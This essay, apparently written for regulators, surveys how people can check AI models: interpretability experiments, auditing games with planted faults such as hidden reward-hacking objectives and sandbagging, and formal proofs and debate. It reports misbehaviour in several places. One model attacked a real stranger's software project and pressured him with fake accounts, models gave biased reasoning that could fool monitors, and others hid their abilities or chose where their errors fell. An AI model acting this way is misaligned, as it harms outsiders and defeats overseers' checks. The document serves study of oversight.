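After reading an explanation, a person may feel more confident about the model, predict its outputs better, or notice more of its mistakes, but these effects don't always occur together. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight variables. Some participants could see the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

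In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-variable formula were much better than the others at anticipating the model's predictions. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The two-variable group was also slightly more confident in the model than people who had the eight-variable version with its formula hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but followed the model's predictions no more closely. On ordinary apartments, people who adjusted the model's estimates were less accurate than the model alone.

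Participants' ability to catch mistakes was tested with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error by about 0.2 standard deviations less than people who couldn't. In a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations, but the difference in confidence was no longer statistically significant.

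Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, the researchers told participants in a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who saw all eight coefficients were also worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw no formula. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, a study of 1,000 people, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) similarly found that participants worked out a model's predictions less accurately as the number of arithmetic operations grew.

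The apartment formula was a completely accurate explanation because it was the model itself. It showed how the model treated bathrooms, but the reader still had to realise that the formula worked badly for an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. A credit supervisor reading a five-variable formula is in much the same position. Both remedies that worked would be easy to copy. Supervisors could write down the scores they expect for some test applicants before seeing the lender's, and software could flag unusual files for them.

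Neither study tested regulators. Participants in the apartment study were laypeople paid a few dollars to judge one price at a time, and a trained supervisor with several weeks to examine a model might do better. The results mainly undermine the assumption that a clear explanation is enough for people to find a model's faults.

### How technical output reaches decision makers

The people in a bank who decide about a model often receive an explanation that a colleague has rewritten. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals about this. One had built a credit-scoring model that used signals such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The business team could not understand the SHAP plots of each variable's contribution because they were used to regression coefficients, so the interviewee made a "translation layer" by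 hand, sorting the effects into linear, inverse and complex ones.

A translation like this makes a meeting possible, but it can remove the detail needed to find a fault. Suppose a customer's score rises with the number of weekly logins up to ten, then falls with each additional login. A manager who reads that the effect is "complex" knows to be careful but can't tell which customers to check.

Another interviewee used language models to turn Shapley values into plain prose. A third warned that such text may bear little relation to the input and said it needs constant manual checking. Errors can arise both in deriving the Shapley values from the model and in turning those values into prose. A supervisor could ask for the values behind a sample of these texts and compare the two.

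According to Evite and colleagues, an earlier study found that SHAP increased finance managers' trust. Trust is a measure of confidence, though, and in the first apartment experiment people could be more confident in a model while correcting it less. The interviews included regulators, but the researchers asked participants what they found useful and did not test whether anyone could find a fault.

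### Auditing models with planted faults

The most direct way to test whether people can find a model's faults is to plant one and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes how one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that grades answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then examined the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

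Three of the four teams found the objective. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. The exercise is therefore better evidence for giving auditors training data than for giving them interpretability tools. It involved only one model, so it could not show how success depends on the type of fault.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 different planted faults. One model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team planted the faults by training models on either examples of the behaviour or documents describing it, then used two methods to train them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced the human auditors and examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.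 The agent could always chat with the model, and it finished by listing ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

The table gives results for some of the tools. For the last three rows, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent to use.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering internal activity to favour honest answers | 22.3% |
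| Reports from a separate automated tester | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue text outside a chat | 58.0% |

Interpretability tools helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their faults from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five tools that used the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on models that had the same training against confession but had learned their faults from examples. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

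In some of the failures, as in the apartment experiments, the agent had the evidence but didn't use it well. One planted fault made a model write code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out features of the model's internal activity related to programming competitions. In response, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. Agents that could make the model continue raw text didn't do so in two thirds of runs, and the method became useful only when another model wrote the prompts.

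The same autoencoder did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, raising the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight. But with two of the tools that generated prompts, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. No interpretability tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, while making that model write users' messages exposed the fault in at least 14 of 16 runs.

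These figures probably understate what a good auditor could do, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model, well behind the best now available. But the agent had ten guesses, which made success easier, and faults planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than faults that arise by accident. Every model had a fault, so the study couldn't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

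A smaller exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute and two partners did include sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four investigators examined five models, two of which were "sandbagging", or hiding their abilities during tests. The investigators could read transcripts, try new prompts and examine the models' internal activity. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly. They had flagged all three sound models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

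The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it was hard to tell whether an improvement meant that a model had been sandbagging. The result is still useful to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do, because measuring a model's full ability doesn't require deciding whether the model was hiding it.

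Probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, did better than prompts and transcripts in this exercise. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the investigators found their results hard to trust. The exercise had only one team and five models, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. It mainly shows that auditors can fail by being too suspicious as well as by missing faults.

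### What it means to find nothing

An audit that finds a planted backdoor or a mechanism for deceiving users gives a regulator a reason to stop a release. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Let d be the chance that the search finds a fault if there is one, and a the chance that it raises a false alarm about a sound model. By Bayes' rule, after a search that finds nothing,

new odds of a fault = old odds × (1 − d)/(1 − a)

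Suppose one in five comparable models has a hidden fault, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 4, or 0.25. With the best tool in AuditBench, the detection rate d was 0.58. If there are no false alarms, the odds after a search that finds nothing are 0.25 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.105, a probability of 9.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates.

| Search that found nothing | Detection rate | Remaining chance of a fault |
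|---|---|---|
| Average tool, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 16.3% |
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 13.9% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 9.5% |
| Best tool, easiest type of model | 86.6% | 3.2% |
| A hypothetical near-perfect search | 99% | 0.25% |

A regulator usually doesn't know whether a new model is of the easy or the hard type, so relying on the 3.2% would be risky. False alarms also make a clean result slightly less reassuring. If the best tool also flagged 30% of sound models, the chance of a fault after a clean result would be 13% instead of 9.5%.

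When the search reports a fault, the odds that the model has one are multiplied by d/a instead. A search that misses most faults can therefore still provide strong evidence when it reports one. Suppose an interpretability method finds only 10% of faults but raises a false alarm about just one sound model in 1,000. A reported fault multiplies the odds by 100, raising the chance of a fault from 20% to 96%, while finding nothing lowers it only to 18.4%. A regulator could reasonably block a model when this method reports a fault, without treating a search that finds nothing as grounds for approval.

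A search can also miss a fault if it leaves out the transcripts that show it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where the company's models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The search found three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had left out. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

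Finding all four incidents again is some evidence that the search works, but a search with a detection rate of only 47% would still find all four 5% of the time. The incidents all came from tests built by the same outside partner, so an unknown incident might look quite different. Anthropic could measure the detection rate better by planting invented incidents of several kinds among the transcripts.

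### Interpretability as assurance

Supporters of interpretability hope that it will eventually give people good reason to believe a model has no faults when they find none. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can currently discover ways around a model's safeguards only by trial and error. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all of them systematically. That would require a method that accounts for everything in the network, because an incomplete one could miss faults.

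Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that current lines of research will produce reliable ways to detect deception in AI systems much more capable than people (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). He argues that interpretability methods make errors, that researchers have no independent record of what a network is "thinking" to check the results against, and that it is hard to prove that a model contains no deception. He is equally pessimistic about tests of behaviour, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around them. He recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

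Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to take useful actions they would not otherwise have taken. This resembles Guo and colleagues' proposal to value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. A paper that specified a change to a model and showed that the change made it safer would do much better by this standard than one that only remarked that its findings "could inform safety research". At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of the submitted papers were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

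Orgad and colleagues nevertheless argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for, and different aims can produce the same behaviour in tests. This is compatible with Nanda's view. If full assurance requires interpretability, and present methods are not good enough to provide that assurance, nobody can currently give it for a highly capable model. In practice, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and mostly about how much partial evidence is worth.

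The leading research teams have changed their plans accordingly. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda co-wrote, Google DeepMind's team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on specific safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months over its earlier goal of fully understanding how networks work (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

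One of the team's reasons is that other ways of monitoring models may be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors based on models' internal activity, but Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Regulators should therefore be wary of a safety case that relies mainly on having examined a model's internals and found no problems.

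An imperfect method can still be worth having if it finds faults that other methods miss. Suppose ordinary testing finds 58% of faults and comes up empty, which leaves a 9.5% chance of a fault in the earlier example. An interpretability method that finds only 20% of faults also comes up empty. The value of this second result depends on which faults make up the 20%:

| Faults the interpretability method can find | Remaining chance of a fault |
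|---|---|
| Only ones that ordinary testing also finds | 9.5% |
| An independent 20% of all faults | 7.7% |
| Only ones that ordinary testing misses | 5.2% |

A regulator should therefore ask a developer how many planted faults its interpretability tools found that ordinary testing had missed. The evidence so far is mixed. In the two cases that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail, the interpretability tools found nothing that the better prompting tools missed. But their planted faults all show up in a model's replies to the right prompt. In the sandbagging exercise, where the models were hiding something from the people testing them, probes were more informative than prompts. Nanda, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, praised probes as a simple technique that works. Probes don't come close to fully explaining a network, but a regulator may not need a full explanation if a probe adds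 a reliable warning.

### Asking the model

A language model can also describe itself. A regulator who asked an AI assistant whether it would help someone make a toxic gas, and why, would probably get a fluent answer. An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to compare such answers with what models do.

The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger to accept it. The model had described this person as a simulated part of the exercise.

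Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident offline. During a long task, the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. They either let the model continue or asked it about the target and the limits of the task.

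With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task's limits. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

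The size of the gap depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception among the seven, never attacked, but this may be partly because it showed more signs of suspecting that someone was testing its alignment.

The answers weren't necessarily lies. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so the question may have prompted the model to consider harm that it ignored while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Either way, an assistant's answer about what it would do is evidence of how it answers questions, and someone has to compare it with the assistant's behaviour before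 a regulator treats it as a prediction.

The reasoning that a model writes while it works is usually more informative. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors that read this reasoning detect misbehaviour better than monitors that see only the model's actions, though not perfectly. But Mythos 5's reasoning was often biased. For example, the model concluded that the target must be an AI agent because the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the target was real, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated.

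Such reasoning could also mislead a monitor. If the monitor accepts the claim that the target is simulated, the attack looks like a legitimate part of the exercise. Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. A better monitor would check such claims against other evidence, such as whether the target's account existed before the test began.

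A model's stated reasons can still reveal differences that don't appear in a count of failures. The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty carrying out the attack, whereas Opus 5.5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If these reasons are genuine, GPT-5.5 might start attacking once the obstacles are gone. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify what models write about themselves, but testers could check this account by removing the obstacles and rerunning the exercises.

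## Evidence a regulator can check without understanding the model

A proof could show that a model has no faults, if someone can state exactly what counts as a fault. Neither the model's account of itself nor an auditor's failure to find a fault can show this. A **certificate** is a proof or other record that lets a computer check whether a system has a stated property, so people can rely on it without knowing how the system works.

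### Following an argument and checking it

Mathematicians now accept results on this basis. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and specialists needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a version that the company's model Claude wrote in 11 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checking programs have accepted it.

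A regulator could rely on a proof about an AI model in the same way, even one from a firm it distrusted. As Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025), it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense in a proof, because a small checking program will reject it. But the regulator still has to understand the property being proved, the assumptions and the checker.

Mistakes in stating the formal property are common. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files behind OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. Such a file can prove the wrong theorem even if every step is correct. To guard against this, a regulator can ask the firm for a version of its system that plainly breaks the intended rule. If that version also satisfies the formal property, the property is wrong.

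A proof applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that the formal model in the proof has to correspond to what the firm deploys. If a lender proves that its score never falls when an applicant's income rises, and then retrains the model, the proof applies only to the old model. A regulator can catch this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model file used in the proof with one of the deployed file.

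The checker is software too, and may have bugs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of solvers, programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT, so that nobody has to trust the solvers. People still had to trust the core proof-checking programs, the compilers that turn source code into machine instructions, a few programs that read input files, and the specifications. An expert can examine most of these once and reuse them for many models.

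### Certificates for neural networks

Suppose a small network compares two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its output is

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and its maker wants to prove that this never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two limits gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high. Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first term is 0 and the output is again at most 1. To check this certificate, a regulator needs to confirm only that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic in each is right.

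The best current tools work in much the same way, calculating limits layer by layer and splitting the problem whenever the limits are too loose. Since checking networks is NP-complete, the number of cases can explode. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven tools performed in July 2025. These are some of the tasks:

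| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controlled systems | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays safe from every state within set bounds, described by 2 to 6 variables |
| Classifier of sentences put to a chatbot | 4,000 | The label is the same throughout a region around known rewordings of a sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for set ranges of five flight variables |
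| Vision transformer for small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of one step in 255 to any of the pixel values |
| VGGNet16, for ordinary photographs | 138 million | The label survives limited changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Katz and colleagues checked the aircraft networks in 2017. Some of the original checks took days, and the competition allowed 116 seconds for each. But for most of the larger networks, the properties to be proved are much weaker. A proof about VGGNet16 applies only to small changes to one particular photograph, and it doesn't show that the label was right. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

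The sentence classifier is the closest of these to an AI assistant. One version has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers, and used the tools to try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a rewording the researchers didn't generate could fall outside the box. It also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, which is far larger than the classifier.

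The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,493 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Three other tools gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Of these, 55 came from a program that searches by sampling and whose makers describe its proofs as unsound. Because of rounding, some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another, so the organisers scored the results twice, once with a tolerance of one in a million.

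A tool that reported a violation had to supply an input that anyone could run, but one that reported a proof did not have to supply the proof for others to check, and its answer stood unless a rival found a counterexample. A regulator shouldn't accept a reported proof on those terms and should ask for a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check.

### Whether understanding shortens a proof

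A proof that treats a model as a black box has to check its inputs one by one. Knowing how the model works might let a proof cover many inputs at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models have only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all and measure the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

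The researchers worked out that the models give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copy the number that gets the most attention. They wrote proofs of a minimum accuracy, each using a different amount of this explanation. Wherever the explanation left something out, they had to assume the worst case.

| Proof method | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
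|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method uses a theorem showing that if this type of network is right about certain simpler sequences, it must also be right about the original. For the sequence 5, 40, 12, 7, the simpler ones contain only 40, 7 and at most one of the other two numbers. Checking only the simpler sequences cut the work by a factor of about four million.

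The proof that needed less computation gave a weaker guarantee. Its bound of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, while the typical model made about 13,000. A regulator worried about one failure in ten million would need the brute-force proof, which tests every input, and nobody can run every possible request through an AI assistant.

The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. The researchers could replace one large table of numbers inside the model with a much simpler one and lose little. But that table is the product of several smaller ones, and when they simplified each of these separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Suppose a network has ten layers, and each adds an error of 0.01 and might double the errors it receives. The worst case is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or about 10, which is useless for an output between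 0 and 1. If the errors were independent and the layers did not amplify them, the total would typically be about 0.03. A proof can use the smaller figure only if someone can show why the errors don't build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which ARC, the project's funder, is now trying to produce.

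Compact proofs may still be useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a more faithful one should support a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. In Gross and colleagues' clearest case, faithfulness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee. A regulator given two rival explanations could compare their guarantees without understanding either one.

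### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse), the kind of work that used to take experts years.

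The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run code on random inputs to check whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software converted these tests into formal specifications that cover every input up to 64 MB instead of a random sample. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

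EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a proof that each of 239 test programs will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input below the size limit. The proof applies to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip and doesn't cover code that the test programs never reach, larger inputs or other kinds of chip. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for x86, a more widely used but more complicated chip design. Both projects examined the compiled program rather than its source code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

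The proofs also don't show that the libraries give correct answers. A library that read a payment of €100 as €1,000 could still satisfy the guarantee. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such errors are harder to deal with because they break implicit rules about what the software should do and rarely set off the failures that automated tools detect. A proof of correctness is possible when a written rule exists. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

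Memory safety is easy to specify because it means nearly the same thing for every program, namely that it never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. A specification can state this in terms of addresses and instructions, without mentioning the program's purpose. "Causes no serious harm" has no such definition. The software that runs an AI assistant could be free of memory errors and still print instructions for making a toxic gas. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

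### Questioning a stronger prover

An interactive proof, an idea from the 1980s, lets a judge with little computing power check a claim by questioning a prover who has much more and may be lying. Suppose the prover tells a colour-blind judge that two balls have different colours. The judge hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A prover who can see a difference always answers correctly, while one who is lying has to guess and would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. By repeating the test, the judge can become almost certain that the colours differ without seeing the difference.

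The same approach can verify a count of failures that is far too long to repeat. Let g(x₁, …, xₙ) be a polynomial that equals 1 if a combination of n yes/no inputs causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The prover claims to know the total over all 2ⁿ combinations. In the "sum-check" protocol, published in 1990, the two proceed as follows:

1. The prover sends a formula in x₁ alone, which it says is the sum of g over all values of the other inputs.
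2. The judge checks that the formula's values at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The judge replaces x₁ with a random number from a large set, and they repeat the procedure for x₂, then x₃ and so on.
4. At the end, the judge calculates g once, at the random numbers, and compares the result with the prover's last formula.

Suppose a system has two inputs and fails only when both are 1, so g = x₁x₂ and the true total is 1. The correct formula for x₁ is x₁ × 0 + x₁ × 1 = x₁, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. A prover that claimed a total of 0 would have to send a different formula, such as 0. If the judge then picked x₁ = 5, the true sum would be 5, but the prover would be committed to 0. It would have to keep defending false sums until the judge calculated g directly. A false claim escapes detection only if the judge randomly picks a number at which the true and false formulas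 agree, and there are few of those. With 100 inputs, formulas of degree 10 or less and 10¹⁸ numbers to choose from, the chance is at most 100 × 10 / 10¹⁸, or one in 10¹⁵.

Adi Shamir used this technique to prove that a judge with limited time can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes a prover with almost unlimited computing power. For 100 inputs, an honest prover might need to add about 10³⁰ values. The judge also needs the formula g, so someone must first define failure mathematically.

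Debate is meant to keep the advantage of a strong prover when no such formula exists. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who wins. Suppose one system claims that exactly three of 1,048,576 transcripts contain a dangerous reply, and the other says there are more. The first system splits the transcripts into halves and gives a count for each. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 20 rounds only one transcript is left, which the judge can read.

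In theory, debate between perfect players lets a judge who can check only short arguments settle any question in PSPACE. This requires the judge to get the last step right, the honest side to be able to find its opponent's errors, and the players to be real opponents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists two related open problems: collusion among AI systems, and how independent the systems must be for such methods to work.

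### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The transcript debate works because the honest system can count the dangerous replies in each half. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem that can arise when an error is much harder to locate than to make. A dishonest debater presents an argument of, say, 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. A judge who examines one step at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw.

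The judge can't just side with the doubter, because a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a sound argument. In the worst case, producing one of these **obfuscated arguments** takes a reasonable amount of computing time, but refuting it takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team therefore expects that debate in its current form won't produce even approximately honest systems.

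The team proposes "prover–estimator debate" as a remedy. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and its opponent gives a probability for each instead of pointing to the false one. The prover then chooses which estimates to dispute. The proof that an honest prover can win requires the prover to estimate probabilities accurately enough to choose what to dispute next. The proof may also require the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts don't overturn the conclusion. The team acknowledges that most real reasoning has at least one unstable point, such as an initial misreading of the question that invalidates every later step.

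A regulator would also need evidence that training produced good players. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. If it did, a proof about ideal players would not apply to it.

### When the model can choose its errors

Even if debate worked, it would not guarantee success in every case. Learning theory usually guarantees success on a share 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error rate, and treats the failures as a random selection from the cases the system meets. UK AISI points out in its agenda that a sufficiently advanced model might control which cases fail.

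Suppose an assistant answers a billion questions a day with an ε of one in a million, so the guarantee allows 1,000 wrong answers daily, and 10,000 of the questions ask whether some dangerous action is safe. If the errors fall at random, the assistant gets one of these critical questions wrong about every 100 days. If it selectively makes its errors on critical questions, it could get 1,000 wrong every day, a tenth of the critical questions, and still meet the guarantee.

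Setting a separate limit for critical questions would help, but the model could still choose which of those to get wrong. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer decides the result. This suits a research question that draws on many answers better than an instruction to open a valve. According to its agenda, the institute is far from being able to build a safety case on such guarantees. It is pursuing them because tests on current models may be too weak and full formal verification may be too hard.

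### Whether to require proof of safety

David Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a full proof of safety would need a mathematical model of the world the AI system affects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate. A regulator could refuse to approve the most dangerous systems without that certificate.

Testing cannot confirm very low failure rates, and a model may recognise when it is being tested. A formal proof covers inputs that no tester can produce, so it would rule out a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. However, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) overstates this when it describes formal verification as guaranteeing security properties "under all possible conditions". The guarantee holds only under the conditions the proof assumes, such as a RISC-V chip that works as designed.

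Supporters add that AI has made proofs practical to produce. The 123 libraries are good evidence of this for ordinary software. Programmers build software from parts with known purposes, and a proof can follow that structure. A trained network isn't designed this way, and the compact proofs lost much of their strength even on a network with a single layer. So far, this progress gives regulators a reason to require proofs for the software around a model, but not for the model itself.

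Critics focus on the remaining premise, that someone can specify the harm. They point out that harm happens in the world, not in the output. Whether a reply contains workable instructions for making a toxic gas depends on chemistry, what the reader can buy and what the reader already knows. A proof would need a model of all this, which nobody has.

Critics also argue that any model of the world leaves something out. Proofs about software, for example, normally assume that a stored value stays the same until the program changes it. In 2014 researchers showed that rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of some memory chips could flip bits in neighbouring rows, and security researchers later used this "Rowhammer" effect to take control of test machines. Engineers usually handle omissions by being cautious, as when they design a bridge for heavier loads than they expect, but that requires knowing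 which direction is safe. Caution can also make a system nearly useless, as it would for an assistant that could reply only with sentences from an approved list.

The last step in the critics' argument is that a capable system or a hostile user will find whatever the model omits. This is unlikely for an aircraft network with five inputs, but it is a serious worry for an AI agent with internet access.

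A regulator can demand proof that an AI system has specific safety properties, even though nobody seems able to prove at present that an AI assistant will cause no serious harm. It could require a bank to prove that its AI agent cannot send a payment above €10,000 without approval from an authorised employee, or that an order to halt cuts off the agent's access to accounts. Ordinary software between the model and the bank's systems enforces these limits whatever the model outputs, so neither the bank nor the regulator has to understand the model. The agent could still persuade the employee to approve a bad payment.
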